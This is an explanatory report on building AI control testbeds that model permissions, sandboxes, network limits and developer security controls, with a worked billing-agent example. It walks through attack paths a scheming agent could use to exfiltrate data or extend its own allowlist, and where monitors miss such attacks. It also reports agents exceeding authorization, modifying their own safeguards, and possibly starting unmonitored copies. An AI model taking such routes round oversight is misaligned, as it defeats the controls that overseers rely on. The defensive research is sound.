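# Modeling permissions, sandboxes and security controls in AI control testbeds

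## What a control testbed measures and what it leaves out

AI control is the study of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if an AI model is working against its developers. Alignment research tries to give a model good aims. Control researchers assume, for the sake of planning, that this has failed, and look at what the model could still do with the access it has. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, an introduction from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls this stance conservative, meaning that designers prepare for a model that hides its aims, whether or not any model does. Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) call control a second line of defence in *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, a plan from Google DeepMind. They do not think current models are strategic or egregiously misaligned.

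The question is practical because AI companies now run agents inside their own systems. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and call other services. To be useful there, it needs mostly the same access that it would need to do damage.

A control protocol is a rule for running an untrusted agent under supervision. In a simple protocol, a weaker model that the developer trusts reads each action and scores how suspicious it looks. Actions with low scores go through. If the score is high, the protocol can block the action, pass it to a human, or have the trusted model do the work instead. Any protocol will miss some attacks and hold up some honest work, so it makes sense to treat it as one layer of protection and measure its failure rate.

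### The parts of a testbed

Researchers measure that rate in a testbed, a simulated work environment where an attack can run its course without hurting anyone. The main task is the useful work the agent is asked to do, such as fixing a bug or updating a configuration. The attack goal, which much of the literature calls the "side task", is a harm that the researchers define in advance, precisely enough to check afterwards whether it happened. An affordance is anything the environment lets the agent do, such as write to a folder or contact a server. The affordances determine which attack goals are possible.

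Two teams then compete. The attacking team, or red team, prepares a model that pursues the attack goal while appearing to work on the main task. The defending team, or blue team, designs the protocol. The red team has to try hard because a weak attack makes a poor protocol look good.

The test yields two scores. In honest runs the agent simply works, and the share of main tasks it completes with the protocol switched on measures usefulness. Attack runs measure safety, which in its simplest form is:

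safety = 1 − P(harm)

P(harm) = P(attack would succeed) × P(protocol misses it, given that it would succeed)

Neither the safety score nor the usefulness score means much alone, because a protocol that blocks everything is perfectly safe but useless. Researchers therefore usually cap how much the defenders may inspect. For example, *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Redwood Research, reports safety at an audit budget of 5%, with the alarm threshold set on honest runs.

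Published examples include ControlArena and BashArena. UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena* describes a library whose environments range from simple programming problems to an infrastructure codebase in which the agent updates cloud settings. Olmo and colleagues describe BashArena as a purpose-built environment where attacks actually execute, but away from any live deployment.

### One task in two workplaces

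In an invented example, a company bills its customers monthly. Every night a program reads the customer records and works out what each customer owes. The totals are wrong for anyone who has had a refund, and the agent's main task is to find and fix the bug. To do this, it has to run the program on some records and install a missing software library. The attack goal is to get the customer records onto a computer outside the company.

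In the bare testbed, the agent has an administrator's account on a single machine and can access the code, the records and the internet. The only safeguard is the protocol, a monitor model that reads the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones.

The other workplace keeps the same monitor and adds four ordinary controls:

- a restricted account, which lets the agent read and write the billing program's folder and use a test database of made-up records;
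- a network that blocks the internet and permits one internal server with approved copies of libraries;
- a log of every command and every refused request, stored where the agent's account cannot write;
- a second reviewer, a human engineer who must approve the fix before it joins the company's code.

None of this is unusual. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) assume a similar baseline for a generic AI developer. They drew it largely from public documents and warn that not every company will have every item.

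| Step | Bare testbed | Workplace with security |
|---|---|---|
| Read the billing code | Open | Open; the log records it |
| Run the program | On the customer records | On made-up records |
| Install the library | From any site | From the internal server |
| Open the customer records | Open | The account has no access; the log records the attempt |
| Contact an outside computer | Open | The network blocks it; the log records the attempt |
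| Submit the fix | Takes effect unless the monitor flags it | Waits for the reviewer as well |

The runs diverge when the agent needs data. In the bare testbed, the attack consists of reading the records and using the internet, both of which the honest task also requires, so the outcome depends on whether the monitor can tell a theft from a library download. In the workplace with security, the account's permissions stop the attack before the agent has any records to send, and the network would block the sending too. The refused attempts also give the monitor new evidence, because work on a refund bug doesn't explain them. Phuong and colleagues observe more generally that good prevention often makes attempts more visible, since it forces them through a few points that defenders can watch.

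The agent cannot read the real records, but it still has one route to them, at least in principle, because it writes code for the nightly program, which runs under its own account and can read them. The remaining attack path (a sequence of steps from the agent's starting access to the attack goal) therefore runs through the agent's fix, which a human reviews. A monitor that is good at spotting strange network connections may be no good at reading a billing function, and the bare testbed would have measured only its skill at spotting connections, which no longer matters much.

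Security controls also change the results of honest runs. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of a standard benchmark, both with everything open and under stricter policies. The strictest policy limited the network to a fixed list of destinations, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under it, every agent completed fewer tasks, with losses of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost 16% to 167% more to run. The agents whose success rates fell the least were not the ones whose costs rose the least. Seven of the tasks had no solution that the policy allowed. Three trials per task are enough to show a spread across agents, but not to rank them. The results are still a good reason to distrust a usefulness score from a testbed without such controls when the real workplace is locked down. Anyone who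 adds controls to a testbed should also first check that the main task can still be done.

### How common the bare version is

There seems to be no published count of how many control testbeds leave out conventional security, so the claim that most do is unverified. Neighbouring fields offer some indirect support, though their tests differ in kind and purpose. Davidovich and colleagues write that existing coding benchmarks evaluate agents "almost exclusively in permissive sandboxes". A review of learning agents for cybersecurity, *SoK* (2026), found that 40.7% of the papers it examined trained and tested agents in contrived or overly simplified environments.

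A count would also need a definition based on whether the rules bind the agent. An environment can be full of access rules and logging settings because the agent's job is to edit them, yet place no limit on the agent itself. Even a "bare" testbed, including its simulated company, should sit inside real isolation, which protects the outside world and is not part of the workplace under study.

### Leave security out, or build it in

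Some designers would leave security out on purpose. If an attack fails because the network was closed, the run doesn't test the monitor, which is the purpose of the experiment. If the simulated controls stop all but one attack in 50, a thousand attack runs leave only 20 that test the protocol, which is too few to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 15% with any confidence. A bare environment is also easier to build, and its results are not tied to one company's security arrangements. Finally, a protocol should still hold when somebody misconfigures the account, so it seems prudent to test it as if that had happened, although it is less obvious than it looks that this is the cautious assumption.

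The nearest published support for this position is a design rule in UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*. Under this rule, an attack goal should not require affordances that the main task does not need, because defenders could then win easily by flagging any use of them. The rule is meant to keep the test hard. It does not recommend removing security, and it in fact favours restricting the model's affordances. UK AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* suggests least privilege as a safety measure, and defines it as giving a possibly scheming model exactly the affordances its job requires. A testbed that follows the design rule strictly would therefore look rather like a workplace that practises least privilege.

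In the billing example, stealing the records is a fair attack goal in the bare testbed, where the honest job needs both the records and the internet. Once a test database and an internal library server replace them, the job needs neither, and stealing the records becomes too easy to catch. The researchers would have to pick a harm still within the agent's reach, such as a fix that quietly undercharges one customer. Researchers who add controls to a finished testbed therefore have to rewrite its attack goals to account for them.

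Designers who build security controls into a testbed worry about whether its results will transfer to a real deployment. Olmo and colleagues found that results from one control setting can be a poor guide to another. Their settings differed in tasks and code as well as security, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from missing controls. They do, however, list permission details among the factors that determine whether an attack works and what evidence it leaves. Researchers in automated cyber defence call the general problem the sim-to-real gap. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap into the fidelity of the simulated network and the way researchers formulate the task, and argues that a faithful network helps but is not enough.

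A more basic argument for modeling permissions, which doesn't depend on evidence about transfer, is that restricted access is itself a control measure. UK AISI lists it as one, and Phuong and colleagues include access controls and environment hardening in their definition. UK AISI also wants control evaluations to test fine-grained permission management empirically, which a testbed without permissions cannot do.

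A testbed can overstate how secure a company is, because simulated controls tend to work as designed and cover everything, while real ones do neither. Agents need deep access to do their jobs, which is why Phuong and colleagues consider it infeasible to rely on rigid boundaries alone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, by its own report, sandboxes only some of its internal agents. A testbed that gave every agent a tightly restricted account and a closed network would miss such exceptions, so a realistic one needs to include them.

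On balance, the bare testbed is better for comparing two protocols, at least on the attacks it allows. It cannot be used to estimate how likely harm is at a particular company, because P(attack would succeed) depends on the company's controls and the bare testbed has none. A testbed whose controls can be switched on and off would serve both purposes, but it would take more work to build and would need a set of attack goals for each configuration.

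### Three questions for a testbed with security

Real companies have hundreds of security controls, but a control testbed can model only a handful, so its builders have to decide which to include and in how much detail. For example, they could turn network access off entirely, or allow connections to a list of permitted destinations that includes a few forgotten entries.

Controls also change how an agent can attack. In the billing example, they closed the direct route but left a narrower one through code review. Other controls might only slow the agent down, or give defenders a record they would otherwise lack.

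Assigning credit is the hardest of the three. In an invented example, 60 of 100 attacks would succeed in the bare testbed and the monitor misses 12 of those, so safety is 88%. With the account, network and reviewer controls in place, only 10 attacks would succeed and the monitor misses 4, so safety rises to 96%. But the monitor's miss rate on attacks that would otherwise succeed has doubled, from 20% to 40%, because the remaining attacks are the ones it is bad at detecting. It would be wrong to report the 96% as the protocol's achievement. The eight-point gain also can't be divided among the added controls from the two scores alone, because the controls did not act independently.

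## Security controls around agents inside AI developers

A testbed that represents an AI developer needs a list of the developer's controls, but no company publishes a complete one. The public information is scattered through safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (the reports that companies issue with new models). Carlucci and colleagues built their generic developer from these fragments and the relevant laws. Their inventory has five AI monitors and classifiers, four pieces of security infrastructure and six human roles, connected by 21 control relationships. Each entry has fields for a controller, an action, the action's target and the feedback the controller receives, which are much the same items that a testbed builder has to program.

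The company is less generic than it sounds, because the inventory by Carlucci and colleagues mostly matches one document, Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview. That document has the fullest list of security controls they found. A few differences between the inventory and the document would matter in a testbed.

### Four technical controls

Access control determines who can reach model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other sensitive resources. Anthropic lists ten measures. For example, a second employee must approve requests for the weights, and users of privileged accounts must log in again every hour. Only approved devices can connect to systems that hold weights. Other measures separate sensitive networks from ordinary ones and limit how fast data can leave, so that stealing several terabytes takes longer and is easier to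 notice. A central system collects logs and looks for anomalies.

Carlucci and colleagues put the speed limit on employees' devices, whereas Anthropic describes one on the network around sensitive environments. Only the network limit would affect an agent that runs on a server and never uses a laptop, so a testbed should use that one. Anthropic's rule that only pre-approved software can run applies to employee devices, so it may not affect such an agent.

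A command allowlist is a list of permitted commands, with everything else denied. In the generic company, software runs a command if its beginning matches the list. Otherwise, the command goes into a queue with its context, and a person approves or refuses it. This is the least well documented of the four controls. Anthropic doesn't mention it in the security chapter of its update, and Carlucci and colleagues don't tie it to a specific document in their notes on sources. The allowlist is therefore best treated as a plausible default.

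Automated security tests ("invariant tests" in the literature) check whether a change to the company's code breaks a security rule. Anthropic's example is a test that checks that two machines that should not be able to exchange network traffic still can't. The tests examine proposed code, whoever wrote it, and return a pass or a fail. In the generic company, a human reviewer receives the result, so a failed test doesn't block the change by itself. A testbed that automatically rejects every failing change has a stronger control than the one in the inventory.

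A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what an agent can do, whatever commands it issues. It might offer only a few tools, block most of the network and make certain risky actions impossible. Carlucci and colleagues assume that the sandbox also reports attempts to exceed these limits, though they note that their sources only imply this. They also write that sandboxes for training and evaluation have no general access to the company's computing cluster. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the sandboxes are "not supposed to" have such access, and says that staff sometimes misconfigure them.

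Anthropic uses either a sandbox or a classifier for its most autonomous internal agents. The classifier is a model that blocks actions it rates as too risky. Anthropic tested neither control against the harms discussed in its update, and thinks Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two.

### The people around the controls

Two of the human roles can block the agent's actions. The command approver decides whether to allow commands that the allowlist refuses, and the code reviewer accepts or rejects changes to shared code. At Anthropic, human reviewers check the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. An AI model also reviews code changes at Anthropic. Carlucci and colleagues have the human reviewer work from the AI's findings, while Anthropic doesn't specify the order of the two reviews. The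 testbed should make the order configurable, because a person who starts from an AI's verdict is less likely to notice what it missed.

People in the other roles mostly get involved after the agent has acted. Auditors read a small share of the sessions that monitors flag, often too late to prevent harm, and pass serious cases to incident responders. Any employee can also report worrying behavior. An executive safety officer decides how widely the company may use a model and can authorize temporary internal use before an audit is complete.

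Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns that users may ignore approval requests or click through them, which creates an illusion of oversight. A realistic command approver in a testbed should therefore sometimes approve a request without reading it.

### A specification for a testbed

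The table restates Carlucci and colleagues' inventory for testbed builders. "No named owner" means they found nobody publicly responsible for the rules. "Unspecified" means their inventory does not give the detail.

| Control or role | Acts on | Blocks | Records | Who may change its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Requests for weights and other sensitive resources | Requests without the required approval, device or network location | Central logs, with anomaly detection | No named owner |
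| Command allowlist | Each command the agent issues | Commands off the list, unless a person approves them | Refused commands and their context | No named owner |
| Security tests | Changes to security-relevant code | Nothing directly; the code reviewer sees the result | Pass or fail | No named owner |
| Sandbox | Whatever the agent runs inside it | Tools, network resources and actions beyond its limits | Attempts to exceed the limits (implicit) | No named owner |
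| Action classifier | Single actions in highly autonomous work | Actions it rates as higher-risk | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Command approver | Commands the allowlist refuses | Commands the approver denies | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Code reviewer | Changes to shared code | Changes the reviewer rejects | Unspecified | Change-management rules; author unspecified |
| Auditor | A small share of flagged sessions | Nothing directly; can escalate | Unspecified | Unspecified |
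| Incident responders | Staff reports and escalated cases | Can undo effects and add patches afterwards | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Safety officer | Decisions about where and how a model may run | Uses outside the authorized scope | Unspecified | Unspecified |

The Forum's brief separates deterministic controls, which apply fixed rules, from probabilistic ones, which estimate whether something is an attack. A builder can program the allowlist and the sandbox as fixed rules, including their configuration errors. To model the action classifier and the human roles, the builder needs error rates, which the inventory doesn't include.

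The last column matters because it affects what an agent can attempt. In the billing example, the network permits one internal server. Suppose that the list of permitted servers is a file in the company's code, and that the agent's account may propose changes to it. The agent can then try to get the list extended, and only code review can prevent this. If the security team keeps the file somewhere the agent cannot write, the agent cannot make that attempt. The first arrangement is plausible, since Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that its internal coding agents can read the code of their safeguards and might try to modify it. Because the public documents don't establish who can edit what, it makes sense to run both versions and report both results.

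### Not disclosed and not done

Carlucci and colleagues found plenty of public detail about how companies enforce rules, and much less about who is responsible for them. Four tasks have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the quarterly summaries that California law requires;
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops;
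- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

Similarly, no public document identifies who wrote the policies that the four technical controls enforce. Code review doesn't make up for this, because reviewers judge one change at a time, and a series of reasonable exceptions can add up to a loose policy.

The study also reports that the safety officer can expand a model's use before an audit, but that nobody has matching authority to cut it back. The study's own table of control relationships partly contradicts this, since it gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope in ordinary scaling decisions. The public record doesn't seem to show who can pull back, at short notice, a model that is already in use.

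None of this shows that the work isn't being done. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have owners for this work whom they haven't disclosed. Their method counts a security practice as present if it is so common that nobody would bother to mention it, but counts silence about who configures or audits the practice as a gap. That is reasonable in a study of disclosure, but it means that some controls in the inventory are inferred from industry custom, and that some owners marked "absent" may exist.

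Some gaps are better established because the developer admits them. For example, Anthropic states that it did not test its sandboxes against the harms in its update. Others concern particular cases. For example, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on a later report from August 2026, lists "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

Anthropic has also redacted parts of its account of two-person approval and of the sensitive access it gives the model. A testbed can leave out a control that the developer admits it lacks. When details of a control are unpublished, the testbed should treat them as settings to vary, because leaving the control out would assume without evidence that the company lacks it.

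### Outsiders, insiders and agents

Anthropic designed its security program to protect model weights from unsophisticated insiders and most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The program does not aim to stop nation-states with advanced capabilities or "sophisticated insiders", and Anthropic says that defending against them would take more investment than it has made so far. It defines sophisticated insiders as people of any skill level who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

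An agent working inside the company already has much of the access that an outside attacker would have to steal, including valid credentials, an approved machine and the ability to read internal code. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same comparison and defines an insider threat as the potential for an insider to use authorized access or knowledge to harm an organization's data or systems, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". This definition covers both an agent that is scheming and one that deletes files by mistake.

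Read literally, Anthropic's definition would make an agent a sophisticated insider as soon as its work gave it access to systems that process weights. Anthropic presumably wrote the definition with employees in mind, but it would place agents with such access outside what the program is designed to resist. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview occasionally receives "relatively sensitive internal access". Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, an idea the company's engineers would have rejected outright a year earlier.

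A testbed with room for only a few controls should start with those that still apply to an agent on the inside. Among Anthropic's ten measures, these include a second approver, separate networks, limits on cloud storage, the speed limit on outgoing data and central monitoring. Hardware login keys, device approval, hourly logins and location checks mainly make stolen credentials less useful, and an agent with its own credentials does not need stolen ones. The hourly login could still interrupt an agent on a day-long task, unless something renews its access.

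Anthropic says that its blocking measures are not directly aimed at the harms in its update. It rates weight security, other blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring together as a weak mitigating factor against the risk that the model copies itself out of the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment by an independent research organization, covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the assessment's conclusion that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small deployment that ran without human knowledge.

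Agents differ from employees in ways that can help defenders. They don't automatically remember earlier sessions, and they communicate mostly through text that monitors and staff can read, so Anthropic expects that a complicated plan would be hard to spread to hundreds of copies without someone noticing. But agents can take many actions between human checkpoints, and many copies can work at once. A testbed should therefore model agents' memory and their communication with each other explicitly, rather than assume they have an employee's habits and limits.

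### RAND's security levels

The common yardstick for protecting model weights comes from RAND, an American research organization, which published a scale of five security levels in 2024. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a developer should be able to stop from stealing the weights:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts;
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
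- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organizations;
- SL5: those organizations' highest-priority operations.

The levels are recommendations, so placing a company on the scale is a matter of judgement. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article by attacksurfaceai, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. This is a commentator's estimate, and it only partly matches Anthropic's public account. Anthropic's program covers attacks by criminal groups, but SL3 is also supposed to stop insiders. Anthropic excludes insiders with access to the systems that process weights, and this is the difference that matters for an agent inside the company.

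A RAND level is also a poor substitute for a testbed specification. It concerns the theft of weights, whereas many attack goals, such as sabotaging code or corrupting an experiment, don't require the agent to take anything out of the company. Two companies at the same level could also give their agents accounts with very different permissions, so a reader who sees "SL3" in a testbed description learns which attackers the designers had in mind, but not what the agent may read, write or run.

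### Guidance and differences between developers

There is little shared guidance specifically on internal agents. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list had no separate title on them. The Forum's June brief covers agents in general and mentions the insider problem only briefly.

Much of the brief's advice still applies, including its preference for limits that are enforced outside the agent's reasoning and that no text can override. The Forum also discusses a proposal that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside all at once. This rule guards against outsiders who plant instructions in what an agent reads, but it works badly when the agent itself is the attacker, because private data and an outside connection are then enough. An agent could comply with the rule and still steal the customer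 records in the billing example.

The Forum also lists as an open research question whether companies can grant permissions only when a task needs them and revoke them immediately afterwards. If a testbed gives every agent a new account for each task, with exactly the permissions that task needs, its permissions are probably more orderly than those in most real workplaces.

Developers also differ in when they require isolation. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI requires it for any workload that runs model-written or other untrusted code. Anthropic's rule depends on how autonomous the agent is, so the same coding job might run in isolation at one company and without a sandbox at the other. Google describes software that checks each proposed action against fixed rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user, though this seems to be a design for agents in general,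 not specifically for those its own staff use. Companies also vary in how thoroughly they track internal computing use, which affects whether anyone would notice an agent running extra copies of itself.

Carlucci and colleagues combine some of these differences in their generic company. They describe one monitoring arrangement that covers nearly all coding traffic and another that samples some kinds of traffic much more heavily than others. A testbed that copied both would not match any real company.

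The details also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also says that the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which suggests that without them an employee's choice of setup could determine which safeguards apply. The models change too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company says it is less confident in its assessment of its newest internal model than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability.

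A testbed specification should therefore name the company the testbed imitates and give the date of the documents it is based on. The generic developer is a good starting point, and a builder can replace its settings with one company's wherever that company has published them.

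## Modeling account permissions, file access and network limits

A permission policy is the full set of rules on what an agent may read, write, run and contact. It turns a developer's access control and command allowlist into settings that a testbed can enforce. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving the agent no more access than its task requires.

NIST, the US standards agency, catalogs security controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). The catalog's entry on least privilege covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so the rule applies to agents as written.

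*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a policy expresses what the user meant to delegate from whether execution complies with it. A testbed builder has to check both, because a perfectly enforced policy can still give the agent access to the wrong folder.

### List what each task needs

For every main task, the builder lists the files the agent must read or change, the programs it must run and the servers it must reach. The list has to be specific, because permission to query "the database" is much broader than permission to query the test database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels, including the tools an agent can see, the file or recipient it names in a tool call, the amount of data a tool returns, and the authority the agent can give a sub-agent.

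Mistakes are easier to spot if the list covers everyone who touches the same resources. For the billing example, it might look like this:

| Resource | Agent | Nightly billing program | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the billing code | Read and write | None | Read |
| Live billing code | Propose changes | Run | Approve changes |
| Test database | Read and write | None | Read |
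| Customer records | None | Read | None |
| Internal library server | Download | None | None |
| Command log | None | None | Read |

*TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, includes a similar table for a planner, an executor and a verifier. The executor can change the workspace and run commands, but it cannot read the full specification or write the final verdict. Security teams call this separation of duties. In its version, NIST also asks that different people administer access and the audit function.

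A testbed builder can check which permissions a task needs by taking them away. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test for a different purpose, to catch malicious instructions hidden in the rule files that coding agents read. The method runs a task with every permission the file requests, then removes one permission and runs the task again from the same starting state. If both results pass the same functional tests, the task didn't need that permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 benign ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

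Shi and colleagues also check that each removal takes access away, because removing the right to read one file changes nothing if another rule opens the whole folder. Even with this check, the method is an imperfect way to write a policy. A successful run shows that the agent can do the task without the permission, but one failed run doesn't show that it needs the permission, because agents also fail by chance. Testing permissions one at a time also misses substitutes. If two servers both offer the missing library, each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but removing both breaks the task.

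Letting a model write the list of permissions unchecked would be risky. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, cite a benchmark in which frontier models withheld access that a task needed and granted unnecessary access.

The builder should also finish the policy before seeing any attacks. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions as they run, used policies written from descriptions of the tools and tasks. These were then frozen, and the same policy was used for ordinary runs and every attack. If a builder tightens a rule after seeing an attack succeed, the policy has been fitted to that attack, and the resulting safety score will be too high for untried attacks.

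### Permissions for a role or for a task

Companies often give an agent every permission its role might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimated how much this adds to the risk. The dataset has 600 synthetic office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labeled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan measured exposure relative to an agent that holds all 15, giving riskier permissions more weight. Limiting the agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of this weighted exposure. Adding a classifier that predicted the necessary permissions from the task description raised the reduction to 84.4%.

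The second figure overstates the classifier's benefit, because the measure counts every removed permission as a gain, including those the task needed. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks, and Noyan had decided beforehand that a rate above 10% would be too high for real use. The tasks are also synthetic. Still, the gap between the two figures is large enough that a testbed's description should state which kind of permissions its agent holds.

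Fine-grained permission control is still uncommon in practice, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), so task-level permissions may not be the realistic choice. A builder who doesn't know how the modeled company sets permissions can run the testbed with and without task-level permissions.

### Give the agent its own identity

The agent needs an account to act under and credentials that prove its identity, such as a password or an access token. A scoped credential works only for particular resources and actions. For example, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that summarizes the open issues in one code repository. A token that can only read that repository is enough for this task and would prevent anyone from tricking the agent into publishing the user's private repositories. But the user's next task is to fix a failing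 build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

A testbed with a series of tasks therefore needs a rule for changing permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying them to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. The testbed can do this by issuing a new credential for each task and cancelling the old one. A less careful testbed would keep adding permissions to the same credential, so that by the tenth task the agent would hold every permission the first nine required. Both arrangements are plausible, but a patient attacker would have many more permissions to use under the second.

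If the agent can ask a person for more access, the simulated person needs an approval rate. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts.

Shared credentials are another realistic flaw. Suppose the billing agent uses an account that belongs to the whole engineering team. The account has to cover everyone's work, so the agent gets far more access than it needs to fix its bug. The log records the account's name but not whether the agent or an engineer used it. Cancelling the credential would also lock out the team, so staff might be slow to do it. NIST's catalog has separate entries for restricting shared accounts and for changing their credentials. A testbed can include the flaw as a setting that gives the agent either its own account or the team's.

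Programs also need their own accounts. If the testbed ran the nightly billing program under the agent's account, either the program would fail because it lacked access to the customer records, or the agent would have access to them too.

### Enforce the rules from outside

Writing rules in an agent's instructions doesn't enforce them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks with explicit limits on what they could do. Across 6,864 runs, the agents exceeded their authorization 19.2% of the time. Ordinary pressures in the work led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did, and more reasoning effort didn't consistently reduce it.

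Tu and Tu trained a small model to use no more access than its task required, which reduced excess access from 4.56% to 0.79% of runs on their own tests. They recommend this training as an addition to permission gates and sandboxes. A control evaluation should not count it as a safeguard, because the attacking model is assumed to be trying to cause harm and can't be relied on to behave as trained.

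Access rules have to hold whatever the agent decides to do. The operating system can make folders unreadable or read-only for the agent's account. A separate program called a proxy can handle all network traffic leaving the environment (egress) and refuse any connection that isn't on an allowlist. NIST describes this arrangement as "deny all, permit by exception" (reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*). Noyan says that a service outside the agent, which the company trusts, must also decide which credentials to issue.

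The testbed should record what the agent tried to do as well as what it managed to do. Tu and Tu have a simple way to measure this. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, accessing secrets, having wide effects and leaving lasting changes. They take the highest score on each over the whole run and compare it with what the task needs:

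excess authority = max(highest authority used − authority needed, 0)

If a task needs a score of 0.2 on reaching outside and the agent tries something that scores 0.8, the excess is 0.6, even if the environment blocks the attempt. The scores depend on human judgment, as Tu and Tu acknowledge, so two teams might rate the same run differently.

### Boundary-Bench as a worked example

Boundary-Bench is the most detailed public example of these steps. Davidovich and colleagues used it for their comparison of coding agents and released it in August 2026. It adds permission policies to Terminal-Bench, an existing set of command-line tasks. It has no attacker or monitor, so it isn't a control testbed, but a control testbed could use much of the same software.

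The benchmark has an open baseline and two stricter levels. Each level keeps the previous level's restrictions and adds more.

| Restriction | Open baseline | Non-root | NIST-derived high | Related NIST controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Administrator ("root") | Ordinary user | Ordinary user, with further limits on gaining privileges | AC-6, least privilege |
| Files | Writable | No added limits | Read-only outside a small set of folders | AC-3, access enforcement; AC-4, information flow; SC-39, process isolation |
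| Network | Open | Open | 205 listed domains | SC-7, boundary protection |

The last column shows which NIST controls motivated each restriction. Davidovich and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a claim of compliance. Settings on a single machine could not establish compliance anyway, since AC-6, for example, also calls for organizations to review periodically whether users still need their privileges. NIST also revises the catalog, so developers who borrow its labels for a testbed should say which version they used. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, a page from the US government's cloud security program, gives the current version as 5.2.0, last modified in May 2026.

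Even at the design's strictest level, the file restrictions apply only to writing. The agent can still read any file it could read before, so the policy limits tampering but does little to keep data confidential. A control testbed with an attack goal such as stealing customer records would need to restrict reading too.

The list of allowed network domains is long and general. Davidovich and colleagues adapted it from the default list for Anthropic's online coding tool. It includes large code-hosting and cloud services, which may provide indirect routes to sites that aren't on the list. The team deliberately didn't fit the list to the tasks. The official solutions used 30 domains, nine of which were already on the list, and the team didn't add the other 21.

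Agents in Boundary-Bench don't know about the policy and find out about a restriction when an operation fails with an ordinary system error. A company might instead tell its agents the rules, which would probably save them some effort but would also show a scheming agent where the limits are. Testbed designers should choose whichever approach matches the workplace they are imitating.

### Test that the limits are active

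Before each run, Boundary-Bench checks its own restrictions. Automated probes attempt forbidden operations, both directly and indirectly, and confirm that the attempts fail. Other probes confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe does not pass, the system discards the environment and builds a new one, and the agent gets no score from the attempt.

Checking that restrictions work as intended is especially important in a control testbed. If the builder thinks the network is closed but a setting didn't take effect, researchers may wrongly attribute a successful attack to a clever agent or a weak monitor. Accidentally blocking the approved library server is just as bad, because attacks and honest work will both fail, and the protocol will look safer and less useful than it is.

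Some testbeds include errors on purpose, such as an outdated entry left in the allowlist. The probes should then confirm that the error is present. Checking that a boundary's rules are switched on does not establish how well the boundary resists attempts to bypass it.

### Check that the tasks can still be done

A strict policy can make a task impossible, in which case failing it is not evidence about the agent. Davidovich and colleagues looked for such tasks by running the benchmark's official solutions under the strictest policy. Fifty of the 89 still worked. The team tried to write new solutions that obeyed the policy for the other 39, and succeeded for 32. Of the seven impossible tasks, six require the agent to write to a protected part of the file system, and the seventh requires a file from a website the policy doesn't allow.

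The audit also found grading errors. One task asks the agent to build a copy of SQLite, a common database program. Many agents built it correctly in a folder they could write to, but the grader checked only where an administrator would have installed it and failed them all. After a correction, success under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6%. The team corrected five graders, changing them only to accept more locations. It left the task instructions unchanged and used the same corrected graders at every policy level.

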